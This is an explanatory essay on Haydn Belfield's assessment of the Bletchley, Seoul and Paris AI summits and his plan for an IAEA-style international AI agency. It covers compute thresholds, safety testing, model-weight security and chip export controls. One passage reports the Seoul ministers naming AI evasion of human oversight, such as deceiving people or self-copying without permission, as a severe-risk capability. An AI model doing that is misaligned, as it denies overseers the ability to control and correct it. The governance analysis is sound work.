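# Haydn Belfield on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the summits that followed

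## Who Haydn Belfield is and what the AI summits are

Haydn Belfield is a British researcher on international security and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) who has spent most of his career at the University of Cambridge. The AI summits are meetings where governments, joined by AI companies and scientists, discuss the most powerful AI systems. The first took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The next two were held in Seoul and Paris.

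Belfield thinks the summits could grow into something permanent. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper he finished in September 2024, he treats them as one stage on the way to an international agency for AI. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He draws a comparison with the late 1950s, when the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

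### Career and affiliations

Belfield joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, in January 2017. He was a research associate and academic project manager there, according to the University of Oxford's page *Haydn Belfield*. He has advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, the European Union, the United Nations and several technology companies. The University of Cambridge also lists him as a research fellow at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and co-chair of the Global Politics of AI Project.

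Belfield has been a doctoral candidate in international relations at Oxford. In his thesis, "Bombs, Bugs, Bytes and Bots", he asks why some arms control regimes succeed and others fail, and what the record on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons can teach people who want international rules for AI. This background partly explains how he reads the summits. Like other arms control scholars, he wants to know whether anyone can check that promises have been kept, in this case by AI companies and governments.

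Before Cambridge, he was senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour MP in the Shadow Cabinet, the opposition's team of would-be ministers. He was also the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. A Conservative government ran the Bletchley summit, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain any praise he gives it.

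His funding and employment matter more. Belfield credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, with making the 2024 paper possible. A copy of his Google Scholar profile lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. His university biographies do not mention the company, and he signed both of his texts on the summits from Cambridge, so any move to the company probably came later, though the date is unclear. The affiliation is still relevant because Google DeepMind builds the kind of model he wants governments to regulate and took part in the Bletchley agreement on testing, so an employee has an interest in how strict the rules are. In the 2024 paper, he looks ahead to a time when developers might need approval before their largest training runs, which is hardly a plea for leniency.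 But he also argues that companies would gain if countries harmonised their tests, because they would no longer have to give the same information to a dozen regulators in different forms.

### Frontier AI, training compute and safety institutes

The governments at Bletchley defined "frontier AI" in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrower systems with similarly harmful capabilities. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model that met it in 2023 may fall far short two years later.

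Belfield draws the line differently. For him a frontier model is one of the largest yet by training compute, and one that may threaten national security. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic a computer performs while a model learns from its data. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single sum such as one addition or one multiplication. The numbers are enormous. Belfield gives these figures for three generations of models from the company OpenAI, the last of which powered the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023:

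| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $50,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | $2.1 million |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $41 million |

Compute rose about 160-fold from the first model to the second and nearly 70-fold from the second to the third. By the time Belfield wrote, several governments had set legal thresholds at around 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly five times his figure for GPT-4.

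Counting compute is attractive because a regulator can do it early. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until at least part of it exists, but the developer has to assemble the chips and electricity beforehand. Meta's Llama 3, a model of GPT-4's generation, needed 16,000 advanced chips in a data centre drawing 27 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. If programmers find more efficient methods, a model below the threshold can do what previously required a model above it. Belfield acknowledges such progress as one way around controls on chips.

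An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its staff try to find out, for example, whether a model would help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, ideally before the public can use the model. Britain announced the first institute in the week before the Bletchley summit, and some of the institutes have since changed their names.

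### Why Britain called the summit

For years, British governments had preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, who policed particular uses of it but not its development. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes how the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 sharpened doubts about that approach. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on the ethics of AI, to be held by the end of 2019. Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and the European Union's power to shape markets, but it could still bring other countries together.

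Matt Clifford, a technology investor who served as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the week after why Sunak had wanted it held quickly (*Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment. Greater spending had reliably produced more capable models, but neither governments nor the companies could predict what the new models would be able to do, and by default a very broad range of people would have access to them.

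About 150 people came, among them ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part. The countries included the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and, most contentiously, China.

China's part in the summit confused some observers at the time. Its delegates joined the first day, which was open to every country and dealt with risks in general. On the second day, ministers from all 28 countries, including China, met under the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, while Sunak chaired a separate session on safety testing for what Clifford called "like-minded" countries only. Clifford denied that a quarrel was the reason. He argued that Chinese companies did not serve customers abroad, that Western AI companies did not serve customers in China, and that intrusive security testing needs partners who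 already trust each other. Aaron Bell, a member of the committee, pointed out that the commercial separation could change.

### What the governments agreed

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement of shared concern. Its signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, either because people misuse them deliberately or because people lose control of a system that does not do what they intended. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and worried that frontier AI could amplify disinformation. They also named more familiar problems, such as bias and threats to privacy. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries to deal with them.

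None of this is binding. The governments "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage", but they set no level of risk at which a developer must stop, created no inspectors, and attached no penalty to ignoring the text. Each country may follow its own approach according to its "national circumstances". The signatories said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans in a "context-appropriate" way, which leaves each company plenty of room to decide what is appropriate.

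Clifford told the committee that the organisers had to keep the text fairly general to find common ground with China. He still counted it a success, though he was judging his own work, because before the negotiations governments had disagreed even about what frontier AI was. He admitted that in the summer the team would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. New Zealand added its name to the text in October 2024.

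The agreement on testing went further but included fewer countries. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China, along with ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Clifford told the committee that companies should not do all the testing themselves, because they lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats and because they are racing one another. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when the company had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that it could take that long again.

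Official accounts differ on how firm the agreement was. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, first describes a joint agreement that frontier models would undergo safety tests before and after release. The commitments it details further down are weaker. Countries committed to develop testing by the state "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models. A company could claim to have kept that promise by giving testers a few days with a nearly finished product.

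All the countries present also backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The report was modelled, with some caution, on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence before they argue about policy. China could take part in the report on equal terms, which it could not do in the testing.

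The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several bolder suggestions: that voluntary promises would eventually need to be made legally binding, that governments should test models early in training, and that a developer might have to prove a powerful model safe before releasing it. Participants also debated open models, which anyone can download and alter, but didn't settle whether their transparency outweighs the danger that they can't be recalled once released. They left these questions to later summits.

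South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual meeting within six months of Bletchley, and France agreed to host a full in-person summit after a year, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, and sixteen companies promised there to publish their plans for managing severe risks. France hosted its summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, under the broader title of AI Action Summit.

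### What Belfield has written about the summits, and when

Two texts matter here, and both predate the Paris summit. The first, the 2024 paper, appears to be his fullest account of the summits. Belfield finished it in September 2024, four months after Seoul, so it discusses Paris as a future event, although it went online only in July 2025, five months after Paris. He is the sole author, but the paper grew out of an earlier report on computing power and AI governance that he wrote with Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others, which is why it gives so much attention to chips and training compute.

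The second text, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), is a policy memo with thirty authors, published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. Belfield was one of the main co-authors, a rank below the four primary authors. The memo describes the first two summits as successful and recommends a more formal structure for the series. It carries a warning that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so points that appear only in the memo are weak evidence of what Belfield thinks. Where it matches his own paper, it is fair evidence that he still held the same view five months later.

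Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's four primary authors, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit as Sunak's adviser on AI, and two of the other authors worked at Google DeepMind. Their inside knowledge of the meetings makes them useful witnesses to what the organisers intended, but they also had more reason than most to say the summits succeeded.

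## What Belfield says the summits are for, and how he judged Bletchley and Seoul

Six months before the Bletchley summit, Belfield was complaining about British AI policy. The White House had announced a package of AI measures on 4 May 2023. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that it did little more than endorse a public event where volunteers would probe AI models for faults. Belfield, who posts there as HaydnBelfield, thought this undersold the package. It included $140 million for seven new research institutes, more than the £100 million Britain had given its Foundation Models Taskforce. It also promised draft guidance on how the US government should use AI. Belfield expected the guidance to be very boring but important, because the government buys so much that companies have good reason to meet its standards.

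That was the American carrot, or incentive. The European Union was developing standards and preparing a law, which Belfield called "more stick". Britain had promised to report a year later on whether it needed new laws. "So we've got neither stick, carrot or standards", he wrote.

This was a quick reply in a forum thread, and Belfield doesn't mention summits in it. It is still useful for comparison, because his mood had changed by September 2024. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he describes frontier AI regulation as government policy in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. His British example is the AI safety institute, which addresses only part of his earlier complaint. The institute could help to write standards, but Britain still had no law on frontier AI, and companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily.

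Belfield doesn't say how much of this change he credits to Bletchley. He attributes the new rules to governments' worries about national security, and expects the summits to coordinate those rules. He also doesn't give an overall judgment of Bletchley or Seoul. His explicit praise is fairly narrow. He calls China's participation "high-level and productive", welcomes the effort to invite countries from more regions, and thinks the series is a natural place to agree common standards. Readers have to infer the rest of his view from the three purposes he gives the summits and how far the first two meetings served them.

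### Sharing evidence

The first purpose is to help governments reach a common understanding of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Belfield's example from Bletchley is the British government's discussion paper for the summit on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. He doesn't mention the Bletchley Declaration here, though it was the meeting's best-known product. His example from Seoul is the interim version of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, and he expected the full version at Paris.

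Belfield cares about evidence because he thinks the scientific question is still open. He says researchers understand the risks from existing models fairly well, but the risks from future models much less well. Governments can therefore disagree in good faith about how strict to be. He expected the safety institutes to narrow that disagreement during 2025 by testing the next generation of models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. He also expected them to share the results at the summits and in their own meetings, leaving out confidential details where necessary.

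Belfield thought that part of the work of writing scientific reports would probably move from the summits to the United Nations, whose members agreed a Global Digital Compact in September 2024. He still expected the summits to remain an important place for presenting the reports.

### An occasion for announcements

A summit also gives governments a date to work towards and an audience, which Belfield calls a "hook". His main example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which tied extra scrutiny to training compute, the approach Belfield favours. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that Biden issued the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley meeting opened.

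The timing fits his point but doesn't show that the summit produced the order, and Belfield doesn't claim it did. A summit can probably change the date of an announcement more easily than its content. The host has more influence, because it chooses the programme. France picked five themes for Paris: public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and a combined one on trust, safety and security. A government that cared mainly about safety could still pursue it, but only within the last of these.

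### A wide track and a narrow one

Belfield says the summits have had "twin tracks", a wide one that includes many countries, among them China, and a narrow one that consists mostly of US allies. He thinks the wide track is good for sharing information and building a common understanding, while the narrow track allows more detailed agreements.

The Seoul summit kept the division that Clifford had defended after Bletchley. The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The leaders' session, for the smaller group, produced the South Korean presidential office's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States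 and the European Union agreed to work together on the science of AI safety.

The narrow track can handle information that governments would hesitate to share with a rival. Belfield imagines one safety institute telling another that a certain company plans to start a training run on 1 September, or passing on a set of dangerous answers a model has given. Britain and the United States had already agreed to run at least one joint test and to explore exchanging staff. None of this would work well among nearly thirty governments, some of which spy on each other.

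His praise for China's participation fits Bletchley better than Seoul. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the 27 countries that, with the European Union, signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Belfield quotes the statement's promise on risk thresholds at length and builds much of his argument on it, but he doesn't mention China's absence. That absence is a serious gap if the aim is for every country with frontier developers to follow similar rules. Through the wide track, China had only agreed to a shared description of the problem.

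### What governments and companies promised at Seoul

The third purpose, which Belfield discusses most, is to bring national rules closer together and make agreements between governments and companies. He considers two promises made at the Seoul summit.

The ministers promised to identify risk thresholds, the points at which a model would pose severe risks if nobody took suitable precautions. They also planned to define the capabilities that could take a model past those thresholds. Their two main examples were giving meaningful help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or self-copying without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

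The ministers say cautiously that they "plan to collaborate" and have "the ambition" of developing proposals. The UK government put it more strongly in its announcement, describing countries as agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. Belfield goes a little further still, describing the next step "as agreed in Seoul" as defining thresholds and agreeing how to respond to them. But the passage he quotes covers only the thresholds and the capabilities. Elsewhere in the statement the ministers accept the need for "proactive measures", without saying what a government should do when a model crosses a threshold. A shared response is a sensible next step, but it is mostly Belfield's own addition.

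The companies' promises were more specific. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, South Korea's Samsung and France's Mistral. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, although China did not sign the ministers' agreement.

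Each company undertook to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what the policy should contain:

- how the company will assess risks before it releases a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions, with an explanation of how the company chose them and specific examples;
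- the precautions it will use to stay below those thresholds, including security for models it hasn't released;
- what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway.

In the extreme case, a company that cannot bring the risk down promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That is a stronger promise than any the companies made at Bletchley. But each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from its government "as appropriate", so two companies could set quite different thresholds and both keep the promise. Companies may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

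Some of the people who welcomed the commitments saw this problem. In the same British announcement, Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, said that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", and Bengio said the promises would obviously need other regulatory measures alongside them. Only three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Belfield could compare these three when he wrote, but they were hardly representative of the industry.

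### How a company policy could become a common standard

Belfield's best example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it has learned from its data. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five levels of protection. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably keep out amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. SL5 is for a company that is a top-priority target of the most capable states.

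Suppose two companies each build a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. One has promised to protect its model against criminal gangs, and the other has promised "robust" security. An outsider can't tell which promise is stronger. On RAND's scale, the first company is offering SL3, and the second has to say what "robust" means. Governments could then agree at a summit that any model with this capability needs at least SL3, and each could write that into its own rules, so that one company's policy would apply to its competitors too.

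Belfield doesn't work through a case in this much detail, but the steps are his. He says most companies and governments agree that security matters, and increasingly agree that it should become stricter as models become more capable. He suggests matching RAND's security levels to the "AI Safety Levels" in company policies (the term comes from Anthropic's policy) and having governments agree on the match at the summits.

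Even SL3 would have been difficult to meet, since Belfield says no company had reached it in 2024. The higher levels would be much more disruptive. Staff might have to accept intrusive background checks, leave their phones outside and work in cramped, windowless rooms. A company that did this alone would find it harder to recruit and would develop its models more slowly, so Belfield doubts that any company will do it unless governments also require it of competitors. I find this the most convincing part of his case for common standards, because it explains why even a company that wanted better security might need a summit to get it.

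The example also makes the method look a little better than it is. Security is a mature field, and RAND had already built a scale for it. Nobody had a comparable scale for how dangerous a model is, and RAND itself calls the assessment of large-scale risks to society a nascent field. Governments could agree that dangerous models need SL3 and still disagree about which models are dangerous. The standard would also do nothing about models that developers release for anyone to download, since there is no point in guarding their weights. Two of the Seoul signatories, Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, were publicly committed to releasing models this way.

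RAND's scale is at least still in use. Researchers have since turned its top level into a draft standard for data centres, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the approach to protecting the know-how behind the models.

### A permanent secretariat

The Seoul ministers promised proposals on thresholds before Paris but didn't name anyone to write them. Each host government staffs its own summit, and the next host starts again with its own people and priorities. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat to carry the work over.

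He gives it two main jobs. Between summits, it would help governments continue their discussions from the last one. After Seoul, that would have meant discussing the thresholds. It would also follow up with companies to make sure they kept their safety commitments. The second job is more delicate because somebody would have to read the companies' policies, notice what was missing and be willing to say so.

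Belfield only suggests the secretariat, saying it "could also be useful". He wants it to be "independent" but led by the government organising each summit. These aims could conflict, because a host that wanted a successful summit, or had a large AI company of its own, might not welcome a public list of broken promises. He doesn't say who would pay for the secretariat, who would appoint its head or whether it could publish without the host's consent.

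### What he hoped for from Paris

Belfield expected Paris to receive the full scientific report, the companies' safety policies and the governments' proposals on thresholds, all promised at Seoul. He didn't predict how many would arrive.

He also says that Anne Bouverot, who was in charge of the Paris summit, wanted to launch three initiatives there. All three appear in *Our AI* (2024), the Artificial Intelligence Commission's report for the French government. The first was a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards for AI systems and for how to audit them. The second was an international fund for AI in the public interest, with €500 million a year. Under the third, anyone investing in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries. Fortune (2025) reported that France and its partners launched a foundation at the summit with a similar purpose to the fund and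 an initial $400 million.

Belfield approved of this emphasis on access and benefit-sharing, by which he means helping more countries gain AI skills, computing power and useful applications. He calls it "an important focus" and considers it part of what an international AI agency should do. Elsewhere in the paper he gives two arguments for sharing the benefits widely. The first is that it is fair, because everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should gain something from it. The second is that misuse of AI in poorer countries could threaten richer ones, which may therefore have to offer something in return for cooperation on safety.

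Others were more worried about the French agenda. After Seoul, CSIS reported that safety would be only one of five topics at Paris and suggested that it might become a small part of the governance discussion. The French commission had also dismissed "horror scenarios" about today's systems ending humanity, a very different tone from Bletchley's. The closest Belfield comes to an answer is suggesting that countries with expertise in AI security could pursue it under the theme of trust. He doesn't consider what would happen if the host had little interest in helping them.

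## How Belfield would turn the summits into an international AI agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, or IAIA. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he gives it the three main jobs that the IAEA does for nuclear energy. It would write safety and security standards (which he calls safeguards), check that countries and companies follow them, and help more of the world use the technology.

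The third job comes from the IAEA's double mandate. Under its statute, the IAEA must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" while ensuring, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Belfield wants the same combination for AI. A country with no frontier developers has little reason to join a body that only inspects other people's data centres, but it might join one that offers training and computing power.

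Belfield may have come fairly late to the idea that the agency should also promote AI. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (July 2024), a short project summary with a recommended grant of $15,000, describes the IAIA as primarily a monitoring and verification body and doesn't mention promoting AI as one of the agency's tasks.

Belfield expects the AI agency to grow slowly, as the IAEA did. The IAEA opened in 1957 with narrow safeguards, and governments did not agree on a model text for its inspections until the early 1970s. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the IAEA. He compares frontier AI in 2024 to nuclear power in 1956 and 1957, when engineers were building the first full-scale plants and regulators were still working out the details.

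### From testing models to agreeing standards

The plan has five phases, and the summits are the third. In the first, the AI safety institutes run the tests of new models that Belfield expected in 2025. They test whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and they track how well models act on their own, plan over long periods and do AI research. Belfield also sees this phase as a test of the institutes, because governments and companies have to find the results useful.

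In the second phase, the institutes develop the network that their governments agreed at Seoul to form. Once they have all tried to test similar models, they will know where their methods differ and where a common one would save work. They could also specialise, with one institute studying what happens inside a model, for example, and another measuring how much a model improves a user's skills in biology. Belfield would call a set of testing steps a standard if the institutes agree that they are the best for a particular danger and each country uses them in its own regulation.

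The network's technical staff can agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous virus, but they can't decide how much help is too much, or what a company must do when its model reaches that limit. Belfield leaves these policy questions to the summits, where ministers can negotiate with one another and with the companies to turn the network's methods into safeguards that someone can check. Summits can also include China, which was not in the network.

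Belfield thought that national rules were already converging, because governments had set their compute thresholds at around 10²⁶ FLOP. This somewhat overstated the agreement, since the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much, and many countries have no compute threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares 20 jurisdictions with significant AI activity, excluding the two leading powers. Seventeen of them define the general-purpose AI they want to govern, but only the European Union and South Korea include a numerical threshold. The jurisdictions mostly cover the same subjects in similar terms, but differ on nearly everything else.

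That matters less than it might seem, because few countries host frontier training runs, and a small country with none can do without its own threshold. But if Belfield wants a worldwide agency with common safeguards, the third phase would have to achieve much more than his example of the thresholds suggests.

### From reading documents to inspecting data centres

In the fourth phase, someone begins checking whether companies and governments do what they promised. The mildest check is whether a company has published its safety policy, a job Belfield also suggests for a summit secretariat. The checker can then compare the policy with those of other companies, with national law and with what the safety institutes have found. If a company promised a certain level of cybersecurity for a dangerous model, the checker can examine whether it had that security when the model was ready, and whether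 it notified the government and let outside testers in.

All this can be done by reading documents and asking questions. Belfield thinks the burden would be low because frontier models arrive in big jumps every one or two years, so there are few to check. But this approach relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and a company wouldn't publish a policy for a training run it was hiding.

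Remote monitoring could help with that. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

The fifth phase is to try on-site audits and inspections. Belfield would limit them to the largest data centres, where inspectors might check a random selection of chips for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. This is a much narrower task than searching a company's files or reading its code. It depends on the fourth phase, because the inspectors need a monitoring system to inspect.

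He is cautious about this phase for historical reasons. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying, which didn't need the other side's cooperation. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have many trade secrets too.

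Belfield sees an advantage in including China, because if every country with frontier developers belonged to the same body, each would worry less about the others cutting corners. But he thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, given China's rivalry with the United States, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

A serious weakness in Belfield's proposal is that the agency that grew out of the summits would probably exclude China, whose attendance is part of the summits' value. The allies could reassure one another, but they would learn little about the training runs that worry them most.

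### Access to chips as a reason to join

Belfield proposes a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, to give countries a reason to accept monitoring. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the IAIA had not found compliant. A country that later met the standards could apply again.

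The threat is credible because few countries make these chips. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and says that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the sensitive nuclear goods that exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country can't escape the threat by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* supports his point about supply, estimating that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

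The agreement would start with better record-keeping. Chip makers and large buyers would report transfers to a registry, which Belfield thinks could begin with only six companies. Sellers would then record who was responsible for each chip, and random audits would check for missing chips. Later chips could have built-in security features, including location checks that time their response to a signal. Members would use access to chips to enforce the IAIA's safeguards only in the last phase.

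Belfield's plan builds on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. He argues that his agreement would be less hostile to China than those controls, because it would offer a way to regain access. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the IAIA will exclude China. For the offer to mean much, the agency would have to be willing to certify China as a non-member, and China would have to accept inspection by a group of its rivals.

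He also expected the controls to continue for the foreseeable future because both American parties supported them. They have continued, with a large exception. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and a rule the following month let officials approve them case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Nvidia has newer chips than the H200, so members could still withhold something valuable. But a country that can get good chips by bargaining with the United States has less reason to submit to an agency.

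In Belfield's most ambitious proposal, the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme. The partnership would exclude adversaries such as China, but it could share redacted test results with them and accept monitoring like that used in arms control to show that it had no secret training runs.

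### The assumption behind the plan

This plan rests on what Belfield calls a key assumption, that AI progress will continue to depend heavily on compute. If developers train models with more compute and data, performance should keep improving reliably. Dangerous models would then need enormous data centres, which governments can find.

Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ and 2,000 times the 10²⁶ threshold. He wants the threshold to rise over time so that it still covers only a few models.

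A run of that size would use tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, the standard unit for comparing AI chips. It would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Very few organisations could attempt it. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would be "much less motivating" if more compute stopped producing better models, if developers couldn't get enough electricity to one place, or if huge data centres became less necessary because algorithms improved or training was spread across many sites.

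### Three objections to an IAEA for AI

The comparison with the IAEA became popular in 2023, and critics soon attacked it. Belfield answers three of their objections.

One objection is that the major powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main governments agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He again relies on the institutes' tests for the scientific questions that remain open. That is sensible, but it means his first phase has to produce much of the agreement that the later phases need. The tests might show less danger than he expects, and governments can change their minds for reasons unrelated to evidence.

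Belfield argues that an agency can monitor the training of AI models even if it can't control every copy of a finished model. He compares training to enriching uranium, which needs rare equipment and a lot of energy. He is answering another objection, that AI is intangible and so harder to inspect than uranium, because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

This is a good reply for the very largest training runs, but evidence since 2024 has weakened it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on machines spread across continents. Those models are small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. But the paper warns that if the method keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. A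 developer could also split a run between cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold.

Detecting training isn't enough. Through distillation, a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers and give it some of the same abilities without repeating the original training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) also points to a gap after training, since many small deployments in different places may together use as much compute as one large one while each is too small to notice.

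Even the chips are harder to track than Belfield suggested. He wrote that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small and insignificant. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

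Such numbers are uncertain because successful smuggling goes unreported. But the trade records also look odd. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Countries can also get round an import ban without smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, mostly through domestic chips and computers rented through the cloud. Belfield anticipated the rental problem and wants cloud companies to report large computing jobs for foreign customers. A chip registry would help with smuggling. No one could rely on the Secure Chips Agreement until both measures worked well, so they are more urgent than his slow timetable implies.

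The last objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that, by most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and catching violations. That is a fair answer, but catching a violation doesn't stop it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (June 2025), Brundage argued that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme showed why a similar agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. A contributor to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, examined Iran, Syria and Russia and found well-documented problems at both the IAEA and the body that monitors chemical weapons.

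The nuclear comparison still has prominent supporters. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, so he knows its problems at first hand.

When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the great powers often disagree. Belfield's chip agreement would partly avoid this problem, because exporters could stop deliveries themselves. It would work best on countries that depend on imported chips, and would do little to restrain the United States, which designs most of them.

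### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

The closest rival to Belfield's plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), came out a few months before Bletchley. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would judge whether that country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them.

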